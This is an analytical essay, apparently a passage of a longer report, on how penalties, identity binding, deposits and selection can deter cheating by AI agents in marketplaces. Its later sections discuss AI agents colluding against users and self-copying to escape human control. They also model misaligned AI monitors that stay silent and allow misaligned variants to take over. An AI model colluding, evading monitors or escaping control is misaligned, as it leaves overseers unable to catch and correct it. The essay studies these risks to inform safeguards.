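Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on language models, but the DeepSeek marketplace was a similar test. A cheated agent paid 1 point to complain and received 3 if the adjudicator agreed, for a net gain of 2. If the complaint was invalid, the agent was fined 2 points on top of the fee. Agents rarely complained, and the study suggests that the fee and the risk of a fine deterred them. The language models had only their instructions and a single run of the market to learn from, whereas the Q-learning agents had thousands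 of rounds to learn that punishing was profitable.

The rule that let marketplace agents drop their partners is closer to what a plant does, since an agent that drops a cheat stops losing goods to it and pays nothing to do so. Honest agents under that rule earned nearly twice as much as those under peer punishment. A platform could offer something similar by refunding cheated buyers from a deposit that each seller pays in advance, so that buyers would gain by reporting bad deliveries. The platform would need proof that the delivery was bad and that this seller had made it.

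## How can a cheating AI agent be identified and held to its record?

A bad record deters an AI agent from cheating only if the agent's owner can't easily replace the identity that carries the record. Most identities that agents use today are easy to replace, so markets need other ways to penalize cheating. They can trace agents to their owners, or hold some of a seller's money until the buyer has checked the work. In either case, someone must still decide whether the work was bad and who did it.

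Plants and fish mostly avoid the identity problem because a nodule or a cleaning station identifies the partner. But an owner can copy, rename or replace an AI agent within seconds, so a buyer may be unable to tell an honest newcomer from a cheat that has returned under a new name (whitewashing).

### A fine can't exceed the price of a new identity

Suppose a seller saves 1 cent each time it sends old hotel prices. Buyers detect one bad delivery in ten, and the marketplace fines the seller's account 20 cents for each one detected. The fine averages 2 cents per bad delivery, which is more than the seller saves. But if the seller can open a new account for 4 cents, it will abandon the old one instead of paying the fine. Its average loss is then only 0.4 cents per bad delivery, so it gains 0.6 cents on average each time it cheats.

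A fine on an identity therefore deters cheating only if

chance of detection × the smaller of (fine, cost of a new identity) > gain from cheating.

The table shows the seller's average loss per bad delivery, in cents.

| Chance of detection | Seller must pay the fine | Seller can take a new identity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 2.0 |

A fine that the seller can't escape deters it from cheating if buyers detect more than 5% of bad deliveries. If the seller can escape the fine by changing identities, buyers must detect more than 25%, and raising the fine to $20 would not lower that threshold.

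A seller that starts again under a new identity pays the registration fee and also loses whatever its old record earned it, such as higher prices or larger orders. A marketplace that treats established sellers better than new ones can therefore impose larger penalties before a seller would rather start again, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation is possible when anyone can change names freely. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner −1. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but not which player is using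 it.

If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. This punishment fails when players can freely change names, because a defector can return as a newcomer. The players could instead all threaten to defect forever after a single defection, but then one mistake would end cooperation for the whole population.

A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with probability *q*. If the population is large and mistakes are rare, the smallest *q* that works is

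q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

When α is 0.1, *q* is about 0.58. Newcomers then average −0.05 points in their first period, and established players average 1.06. A player that cheats and changes its name gains 1 point at once, but if it is still in the game in the next period, it gets 1.11 points less than an established player. It has a 90% chance of staying that long, so its expected loss is exactly 1 point, which cancels the gain from cheating.

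The dues lower the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 in this example. Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement can do significantly better when players can freely take new names and occasionally make mistakes. Established players must out-earn newcomers by enough that nobody wants to start over, and a transfer from newcomers creates this difference with the least waste. When an established player defects against a cooperating newcomer, the pair's total falls by 1 point, but when both defect it falls by 2. By this reasoning, an unpaid trial order, which gives the buyer free data, is better than an opening round of mutual defection.

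A marketplace could instead charge an entry fee for each name. The fee only transfers money, but it is hard to set when some players are richer than others. In one of the paper's examples, money is worth a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. A fee that stops a wealthy player from cheating to gain 1 point would have to be worth over 100 points to a poor player, who can expect to earn only about 10 points before leaving. Likewise, a fee that deters a large company's agents from cheating could keep a hobbyist's agent out.

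### One owner posing as many

An owner can also use many names at once and have some of them praise the others. Computer scientists call such false identities *Sybils*. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that no large open system can prevent them in practice without a central authority that certifies identities. Without one, two strangers can prove they are separate parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. But a company with 1,000 times the computing power of the smallest honest participant can solve 1,000 puzzles at once and pass as 1,000 participants. If the puzzles come one after another, it can reuse the same computers and pass as any number of participants.

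Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a new member needs only three others to vouch for it, a cheat with three accepted names can admit as many more names as it likes.

The ERC-8004 agent registries went live in January 2026 and held more than 550,000 identities by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). Xiong and colleagues found that owners had registered nearly half of the agents on the Ethereum network in batches of up to 182. The registries stop owners from rating an agent from the account that owns it, but owners can open another account. On each of the three networks studied, a single top rating could lift the median rated agent above a score of 90. Submitting a rating typically cost between a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents.

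The study flagged 59–91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as likely Sybils. Without their reviews, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum would have no feedback left, as would 78% and 87% on the other two networks. It flagged them based on signs of coordination, such as accounts that received their first money from the same source, so some of those reviewers may be genuine.

An agent's identity in these registries is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a cheat may be able to buy a good record instead of building one. Honest owners can have trouble showing that separate records belong to the same agent. In *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer describes an agent registered on three networks, with three separate reputation scores and no public proof linking them.

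### Tying agents to their owners

An ID can refer to a running instance of an agent, to the model behind it or to its owner. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposes IDs for instances, such as a single chat session. These would help investigators work out what happened, but a cheat can end one session and start another with a new ID. An ID for the model is too broad. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share the same hash (a digital fingerprint) of the model's weights. A market that blocked that hash would also exclude every honest user of the release.

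The owner is usually the best target for a penalty, because the owner gains from the cheating and can change or retire the agent. Penalising the owner requires a link between owner and agent, which Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call *identity binding*. Someone checks the identity of a person or company and then connects an agent, or its actions, to that identity, much as a registry connects a car's licence plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when needed. But criminals could steal the IDs or use them to find valuable targets, and less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

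Friedman and Resnick suggested a way to keep people's identities private while stopping them from changing names. An intermediary certifies one permanent name per person in each market. It uses a blind signature, which lets it certify the name without seeing it, much as someone could sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. An owner of AI agents could have one such name in each marketplace and use it for all its agents, so that replacing an agent would not clear the owner's record.

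The difficulty is ensuring that each owner gets only one name. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive and can become a bottleneck. An owner could still get another name by founding a new company or using somebody else's identity.

China has built a national system that links agents to verified owners. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, and its authors include staff of bodies that run it. The police ministry checks a person's identity once and gives the State Information Center, a government body, a reference number without the name. The centre then links that number to each of the person's agents. Businesses learn only that a verified person is behind an agent. To identify that person, a legal authority must compel both bodies to help. Registration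 is voluntary, and the public launch was planned for the third quarter of 2026.

This system is better suited to serious fraud than to cheating over a few cents, because nobody will start legal proceedings over a five-cent order. A cheated buyer may also not recognise the same owner's next agent, since the owner can link a new one without another identity check and its public address reveals nothing about the owner.

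Shared standards for identifying agents were still at an early stage in late 2026. In June, China released its first national standards for connecting AI agents, which include a unified identity framework (Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US federal standards agency, reported that people often give their passwords to agents, so a business may be unable to tell the agent from its user. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, bound to whoever operates it, but says work on standards for consumers' agents is still in its early phases.

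Security advice can also conflict with keeping a lasting record. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving agents short-lived identities, which limit the damage if someone steals one. The two aims are compatible if each temporary identity is linked to a permanent one for the owner.

### Deposits, held payments and shared records

A marketplace that already holds a seller's money can impose a penalty even if the seller disappears. If buyers detect only one bad delivery in ten, the hotel-price seller must stand to lose more than 10 cents. The marketplace can hold the buyer's 5 cents until the buyer has had time to check the prices, and a 6-cent deposit from the seller brings the total at risk to 11 cents.

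The deposit has to grow with the number of open orders. If one deposit of 6 cents covered 100 orders, a seller could cheat on all of them, save $1 and lose only 6 cents beyond any payments withheld. Requiring a separate 6-cent deposit for each order solves this but ties up $6, which is harder for a small seller than for a large one.

Held payments also give buyers a chance to cheat. A buyer can use the prices and then report that they were wrong. Somebody has to settle the dispute, and even a brief review could easily cost more than a five-cent order. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to deposits because fees need no central authority to judge who misbehaved.

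*AgentValve* limits how much buyers can lose instead of trying to recover the money. Agents extend trust to one another through links, each with a limit measured in money. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of links with enough unused trust connects them. The payment reserves an equal amount of trust along the chain until the buyer reports on the work. A good or neutral report frees that trust, and a bad one uses it up permanently. If honest agents have extended two links of 10 units each to a cheat and its fake identities (Sybils), buyers can't have more than 20 units at risk, however many identities the cheat creates.

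The limit held in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 Sybils. But a cheat can earn more trust by first doing good work. New sellers also pay a fee to get their first link, another form of dues. The system costs about 4 to 21 cents per common payment, so it makes little sense for a five-cent order.

Chan and colleagues propose shared incident records, which could warn buyers in one market about an agent that cheated in another. The records work only if the agent keeps its name or the record identifies its owner. People may also hesitate to report cheating. On eBay, users apparently avoided leaving negative comments because they feared getting them in return.

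False complaints can be as easy to make as false praise. More than 98% of feedback in the ERC-8004 registries had neither proof of a purchase nor a link to a task. A market could accept only reports that include proof of a purchase. A cheat could still buy from itself to produce the proof, but it would at least have to pay the transaction fees.

### Who pays when several agents share the work?

When several agents produce a report, a buyer may know that it is bad without knowing which agent is responsible. Each agent can sign its own part, but the signatures may not show which agent caused the error. For example, if one agent supplies an old price and another uses it in a travel plan, the second agent's signed work is also wrong.

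In China's system, an agent's helpers can share its cryptographic key, so their signatures look identical and blame falls on the whole group, which He and colleagues call a limitation. This is less of a problem for penalties, because all those agents answer to the same owner, who can find the faulty helper and has a reason to replace it. The group resembles a root nodule that holds a single bacterial strain, where sanctions on the whole nodule work well.

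Joint liability is harder to justify when the agents have different owners, because an honest agent can lose its pay over its partner's bad work. Similarly, when a pea plant sanctions a root nodule containing both a good strain of bacteria and a cheat, the good strain loses support too. But joint liability also gives an honest agent a reason to check its partner. Suppose two agents split 20 cents equally for a report, but neither is paid if the report is bad. If a randomly chosen partner does bad work 20% of the time, an honest agent loses an average of 2 cents per report. If it can check its partner's part for 1 cent and replace a bad partner before delivery, it will. The buyer then benefits from checks by an agent that may understand the work better than the buyer does.

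If the check costs 3 cents, or the platform assigns partners that the agent can't refuse, the same rule only punishes the honest agent for bad luck. The problem is worse in larger groups. An agent with nine such partners would go unpaid for 87% of its reports, even if its own work were always good. Its checks would also protect every other honest member, which gives each member a reason to leave the checking to others (second-order free-riding).

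Joint liability therefore makes sense when members can choose one another and can check one another's work more easily than the buyer can. Otherwise, the buyer does better to order and pay for each part separately, much as a plant can respond to each nodule individually.

### When the work is hard to check

A plant can use the nitrogen it receives at once, so it needs no separate test of the service. Some of what AI agents sell is almost as easy to check. Chan and colleagues note that a buyer who doesn't know how reliable a programming agent is can still test its code with software. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and code that passes may still have a security flaw. A buyer of a market report might have to repeat much of the research to find out whether the seller left something out.

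ERC-8004 includes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but it wasn't yet running on the three networks that Xiong and colleagues studied up to May 2026. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a checker could rerun the task with its own money at stake, or rely on secure hardware or zkML, a mathematical proof that a model performed a given computation. These methods can show that the agent ran the program it promised, but not that a report's conclusions are sound.

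Certificates can mislead when nobody checks the certifier. TrustARC certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them, and one analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Dishonest sites had more to gain from the certificate. Another AI agent could check the seller's work cheaply, but it may miss the same errors as the seller if both run on the same model.

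Buyers can save money by checking only some of the work if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an agent sells reports for $5, saves $2 by doing one badly, and a thorough check costs $4 and always reveals bad work. Buyers must check a share of reports at least equal to the gain from cheating divided by the most the seller can lose. The table shows the result when the market holds the payment until the check is done.

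| What the seller can lose | Reports to check | Average cost of checking per report |
|---|---|---|
| Payment only ($5) | 40% | $1.60 |
| Payment and a $5 deposit | 20% | $0.80 |
| Payment and a $20 deposit | 8% | $0.32 |

Larger deposits allow fewer checks, but they make each mistake a checker makes more costly. If the checker wrongly fails an honest report, the seller with the $20 deposit loses $25.

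## What takes the place of natural selection among AI agents?

Among AI agents, people's decisions do most of what natural selection does among bacteria. A starved strain of bacteria becomes rarer without any bacterium understanding why, but a penalty on an AI agent has an effect only if the agent responds to it or somebody retrains, alters, retires or stops using the agent.

### Four ways a penalty can work

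The times in this table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| What happens after a penalty | Who decides | How soon | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reasons about it | The agent | At its next decision | That agent, while it has a record of the penalty |
| Someone retrains the model on the results | Whoever trains the model | Days to months | Every agent that runs on the new version |
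| The developer alters or retires the agent | The developer | Minutes for new instructions, months for a new model | Every agent of that kind |
| Users switch to another agent | Each user | Minutes for one user, perhaps years for a whole market | How common each agent is |

Reasoning is the fastest way for a penalty to change an agent's behavior, but it is also the least reliable, because the agent has to notice the penalty, connect it with what it did, and expect the same to happen again. The Qwen models in Teo's study mostly kept contributing their usual amount even when other players could fine them.

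Retraining lasts longer, but its effect depends on what the developer rewards. If the reward is profit, and buyers catch so few stale deliveries that cheating is profitable, retraining makes the agent cheat more. If some buyers check and the agent can tell which, retraining makes it honest only with them.

A developer can rewrite an agent's instructions in minutes, but needs a reason to. The company behind our hotel-price seller has no financial reason to fix the agent until fines and lost orders outweigh what the agent's cheating saves. The maker of the underlying model has even less reason if it charges for computing, because it earns the same whether the prices are fresh or old.

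Users switching between agents is the closest of the four to natural selection, because it changes how many agents of each kind there are. But users choose an agent for what it does for them, which may include cheating others.

### Do higher-earning agents spread?

In *CoopEval*, cooperation rose to almost 1 in a simulation that assumed higher-earning models spread. Tewolde says only that this may happen, and whether it does probably depends on how much a user trades.

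Suppose one agent earns its user 1 cent more per order than another, and switching takes an hour of work worth $50. A user with 100 orders a month gains $1 a month and needs more than four years to recover the $50. A company with 100,000 orders a month recovers it in a day and a half. Selection by earnings could be strong among large traders and almost absent among small ones. The same is true of penalties, since a fine averaging 1 cent per order gives the small user little reason to switch.

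Where users do choose agents by their earnings, the rules of the market determine which agents spread. In the public goods game, a lone free-rider earns more for its user than the contributors earn for theirs, so free-riding spreads. If a contract makes free-riding unprofitable, the same users switch to agents that cooperate, so selection by earnings strengthens an arrangement like this but can't replace it.

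### Breeding and natural selection

Developers can also select for traits that have nothing to do with earnings, such as obedience. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, use this to answer the argument that competition between AI companies is a form of natural selection and will therefore produce selfish, power-seeking systems. Natural selection in the minimal sense requires only that individuals differ, that some leave more offspring than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. AI products sold in a market meet all three conditions.

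Breeders have made many dog breeds meek by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated by that test, since people decide which ones to develop and release. The traits that spread depend on what those people want. Domestication doesn't make the systems safe, as people have also bred dogs to fight.

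Competition can even make a product safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it and regulators demand it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

The example doesn't carry over well to free-riding. A passenger suffers if the plane crashes, but the user of a free-riding agent gains at other people's expense. Customers therefore have no selfish reason to avoid such an agent unless rules, liability or penalties give them one. An agent could be fully domesticated, doing exactly what its owner wants, and still cheat everyone else. Boudry and Friederich argue that markets need not produce AI systems with selfish drives of their own, but this doesn't imply that markets will produce agents that trade fairly.

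Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object in *Evolvable AI* that the breeders may not stay in control. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all select for different things. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then end up favouring the versions that evade its filters.

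Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different aims produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and this variety of aims makes it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere. The reply is weaker for agents that trade. Their owners may disagree about much else, but nearly all of them want to pay less and earn more, so their separate choices could all favour free-riding wherever it is profitable.

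Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare failures. Suppose an agent cheats on one order in 1,000. A test of 100 orders would have less than a 10% chance of revealing this, but over a million orders the agent would cheat about 1,000 times. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this limitation is probably real but points out that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing about genes.

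He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That seems too strong for trading agents. If users choose agents by what they earn, or developers retrain them based on their profits, successful cheating affects which versions become common. The agent doesn't have to want anything for this to happen, just as the bacterium doesn't.

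If AI agents copied themselves without human control and paid for their own computing, sanctions would work on them almost exactly as they work on bacteria, because an agent that lost its customers could afford fewer copies. Both sides of the debate regard this situation as dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. Boudry expects some agents to escape human control eventually, by accident or on purpose, but compares the likely result to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that any imperfect attempt to remove such agents would favour those best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need measurable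 thresholds to tell when a system has come too close to escaping human control.

### Copies that serve rival users

Thousands of agents can run on one model, so a single update can change them all. If an update makes the model reuse week-old hotel prices, every seller running on it may start sending stale data on the same day. Another update can remove the fault from all of them at once, which no plant can do to its bacteria.

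Penalties, however, have little effect on the model. Suppose 10,000 owners run sellers on the same model and a marketplace bans one owner. Even if that owner closes down, the model's maker loses about a ten-thousandth of its income from these sellers. The maker has a strong reason to act only when many owners are penalised for the same fault, or when a regulator or the press takes an interest.

These copies share their weights, but they differ from genetic clones because their gains go to different people. Bacteria descended from a single cell share a reproductive interest, which is why sanctions on whole nodules work best when the bacteria inside are close relatives. If one bacterium gives up 1 unit and its clone gains 2, their shared genes come out ahead. But when an agent gives up 1 point and another agent on the same model gains 2, the first agent's user has lost a point to someone who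 may be a competitor.

### Cooperating with a copy

Copies might still cooperate because they tend to make the same choice. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy with the same instructions and information. If both are almost certain to choose alike, the agent can expect about 2 points if it cooperates and about 1 if it defects. The agent's choice is evidence of what the copy will do, and evidential decision theory uses that evidence when comparing the expected payoffs, so it recommends cooperating.

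*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to agents that are similar but not identical. In its model, an agent considering changing its choice assumes that the other agent will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current choice. The table applies this model to the prisoner's dilemma used throughout.

| Chance that the other makes the same change (*b*) | Expected points from switching to cooperation (staying gives 1) | Expected points from switching to defection (staying gives 2) |
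|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 |

Above 50%, agents that both defect would each do better to switch, and agents that both cooperate would each do better to stay.

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. The two agents are isolated, so neither choice affects the other, and defecting brings 1 point more whatever the copy does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that cooperation has the higher expected value if the agent uses conditional probabilities (how likely the other agent is to cooperate, given that the first one does), but defection has the higher expected value if the agent counts only what its own choice causes. On this view, similarity makes the copy's choice easier to predict but gives no reason to cooperate.

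In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) avoid the dispute by looking at the owners instead of the agents. Each owner submits a program, and before choosing, each program receives a number that measures how different the two programs are. The simplest programs cooperate if that number is at or below a threshold and defect otherwise.

In one example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. Each program receives a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both owners set a threshold of 1, the programs always cooperate and each owner gets 3. If one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, its program defects 20% of the time. But the programs are now less alike, so the other program defects 10% of the time. The owner who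 lowered the threshold gains 0.2 points from its own program's defections and loses 0.3 from the other program's, so its average payoff falls to 2.9.

Changing a program changes the number that the other program receives, so even a causal decision theorist would leave the threshold at 1, without having to treat the choice as evidence. But the number has to be accurate, and if both programs always defect, neither owner gains by changing their program alone.

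Ordinary training also tends to miss the cooperative solution. In a more complex version of the game, Oesterheld and colleagues alternately trained two neural networks to do as well as possible against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. When they first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. Average payoffs in these runs were a little over halfway between those for full defection and those for full cooperation, and the networks had cooperated more before they trained against each other. A developer that retrains agents on their results may therefore lose this kind of cooperation.

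Cooperation may depend heavily on how much the programs can see of each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) simulated populations in a prisoner's dilemma with partial transparency. In one setting, mutual defection was the only stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but every population reached full cooperation at 0.48.

### What language models do with a similarity score

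Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the models were told nothing about similarity, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the shift between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80% (70% of the time) and never at 100%.

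In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperating as the best choice for themselves and hardly ever mentioned the other player's welfare, so the result is relevant to agents with selfish instructions. But the source of the score had little effect. The models responded in much the same way whether it supposedly reflected moral dilemmas, personality tests or expert-level science questions. When the models were told that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, at a score of 100%. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

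Models also overestimated how similar they were to one another. Different models often gave different answers to the science questions, and they nearly always defected when their similarity score was based on how often those answers matched. When a model instead read another's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, it gave much higher scores, and the models cooperated far more. They gained from this because both sides made the same mistake, but an agent would be wrong to trust a cheat on the same basis.

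When the scores were based on actual agreement about moral or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. Repetition achieved slightly more in the same game in *CoopEval*, which used somewhat different models. Similarity works in a single round and needs no contract, but it worked poorly with more than two players, so it probably wouldn't save the shared hotel table.

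In a market, a cheat could exploit this by claiming to be similar. Even if a selling agent does run on the same model, that would prove little, because its owner may have given it different instructions. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy would need the same prompt and supporting software as well as the same model. They also warn that similar agents could collude against their users or third parties.

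### Agents that copy their group

Behaviour can also spread among agents without anyone selecting, retraining or copying them, because language models imitate what they see others do. Chen (2026) tested this in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided 10 more points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group.

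When agents could keep none of the points, the group name alone typically produced a gap of about 6 points in favour of their own group among the twelve OpenAI models that responded strongly to it. The gap fell to about 2 when they could keep points for themselves. Experience mattered more in that case, as playing the ten rounds added between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. This favouritism extended to strangers with the same group name.

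Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When everyone in the invented history shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When the agent's own group favoured the other group, all fifteen OpenAI models did the same. So the agents were following the behaviour they had observed more than group loyalty. Claude Opus 5.5 was a partial exception, since it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

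Copies of one model can look fairer than they are. In the real rounds, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but after an invented history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more. The copies had stayed fair in the real rounds because they all started fair and then followed one another. If the first few agents in a market cheat, later ones might follow them too, although Chen's agents shared points and did not trade.

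An individual's record could override the group's. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured an outsider who had been generous to them over a member of their own group who had been stingy, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. A buyer that runs on a small model might therefore keep trusting a bad seller because the seller belongs to a familiar group.

Chen also tested how a group can recover after some of its members mistreat another. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored the victim's attachment to the group better than an apology or the return of the points did. Victims played by the stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing. The test measured how victims responded, so it is not evidence that a reprimand would make the offenders behave better. With GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect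 of the group's history.

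## When do sanctions fail against capable or colluding agents?

Sanctions fail against capable AI agents when the agents can escape detection or need nothing that the other side could withhold. They also fail when many of the agents that should report cheating are cheating themselves. Collusion is a different problem, because colluding agents keep their promises to one another but harm somebody outside the group.

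Mohseni treats humans and AI systems as unequal partners in a mutualism and argues that, as AI grows more capable, mutual dependence will not keep the relationship good for humans. Humans would then have to rely on alignment, meaning how much weight an AI gives to their welfare relative to its own goal. Alignment lasts only while something reliably penalises AI systems that lack it.

### When cheats do the monitoring

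The part of the model closest to a market of agents is a population of AI variants that compete for resources. An aligned variant leaves some of its resources to humans, while a misaligned one leaves nothing. Each variant spreads in proportion to what it keeps, so a misaligned variant has an advantage unless it gets caught. Misaligned variants spread when

chance of detection × fraction of resources removed < share that aligned variants leave to humans.

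Like the hotel-price seller, a misaligned variant benefits from cheating only if the gain exceeds the average penalty. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 0.2 of their resources, and monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability 0.8 and remove half of its resources. The misaligned variant loses 0.4 on average and keeps 0.6. An aligned variant keeps 0.8, so it spreads faster.

That holds as long as the monitors stay reliable. But one frontier AI agent is typically used to monitor another, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the monitors come from the population they watch, and misaligned monitors report nobody, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread.

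| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Average loss | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Below one half, misaligned variants die out. Above one half, they take over. In general the tipping point is

1 − share left to humans / (fraction removed × initial chance of detection),

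which here is 1 − 0.2/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5. If the initial chance of detection were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the tipping point would drop to 20%, and at 0.4 even a few misaligned variants could spread. Removing everything from a variant that gets caught, with detection back at 0.8, would raise it to 75%.

In Mohseni's model, sanctions work best when cheats are rare and break down when cheats are common. Foster and Kokko's hosts had the opposite problem, since they stopped choosing between partners when cheats became rare.

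Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. If detection stayed at 0.8 regardless of how many agents were misaligned, misaligned variants would decline even from 90% of the population. But a model from another company may not count as an outsider if it shares the same faults or treats the agent it watches as one of its own kind. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends cooperating with a near-copy. A monitor that reasoned this way might be lenient toward an agent that resembled it, although favouring a decision theory is weak evidence of how a model would monitor.

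The tipping point also depends on the pessimistic assumption that misaligned monitors stay silent. A selfish monitor might report its competitors if it earned something for each report, just as Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents learned to punish defectors for a bounty. Variants that keep resources also spread only if people let them. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a variant as a sanction, so the condition covers such decisions, but it then depends on how often developers notice a fault that makes their product more profitable.

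Even AI systems that care about humans can leave the giving to others. When one system gives resources to humans, every other system that cares benefits without giving anything, so giving becomes a public good. The systems that give least keep the most and grow fastest. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little, the humans' share eventually falls to the level that only restores the position they had before AI, or lower. One well-aligned AI therefore can't protect humans by itself.

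### What the weaker side can withhold

A bean plant can sanction a nodule because the bacteria inside it have nowhere else to feed. In Mohseni's model, humans would have two kinds of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them. The AI may depend on what humans supply, such as labour and chips, or humans may be able to make it worse off if cooperation breaks down.

An AI that could produce 80% of its output without humans would lose 20% if they stopped cooperating, so it would leave them at most 20% of the resources in exchange for their help. If a conflict would also destroy 20% of its potential output, it would leave them up to 40%. The table gives these limits at four levels of independence.

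| Output the AI could produce without humans | Most it would leave to humans | Most it would leave if conflict also costs it 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |

In Mohseni's main illustration, AI makes the resources humans hold three times as productive, so humans need a third of all resources to be as well off as before AI. Trade alone could get them that share in the first two rows. In the third row they also need the threat of conflict, and in the last row trade and the threat together aren't enough.

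Greater capability alone does not change the limits for trade, because it raises what the AI produces with and without humans by the same proportion. But it weakens threats, since damage worth 20 units is 20% of an output of 100 and only 2% of an output of 1,000.

Humans can get much less than these limits allow. A strong bargainer only has to offer enough to keep the other side working, or as much as the other side would have if talks failed, and that can be less than humans had before AI. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Trade could have left both sides better off in 62% of them, but if the AI didn't care about humans, the agreement left both better off in only 37%. The percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

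Having something the AI needs also helps a group little if others can supply it. The AI buys from whichever group asks least, and the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. In one example Mohseni computed, a group making up 5% of the population controls an input that the AI can't get elsewhere. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI can produce about 92% of its output alone. Everyone else needs a highly aligned AI to stay better off by the time it can produce half, partly because Mohseni gave them less bargaining power.

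Small buyers of AI services are in a similar position. A marketplace, however, has leverage over a seller because a ban withholds the orders of all the marketplace's buyers at once. Whether small buyers benefit from that leverage depends on how the marketplace treats them.

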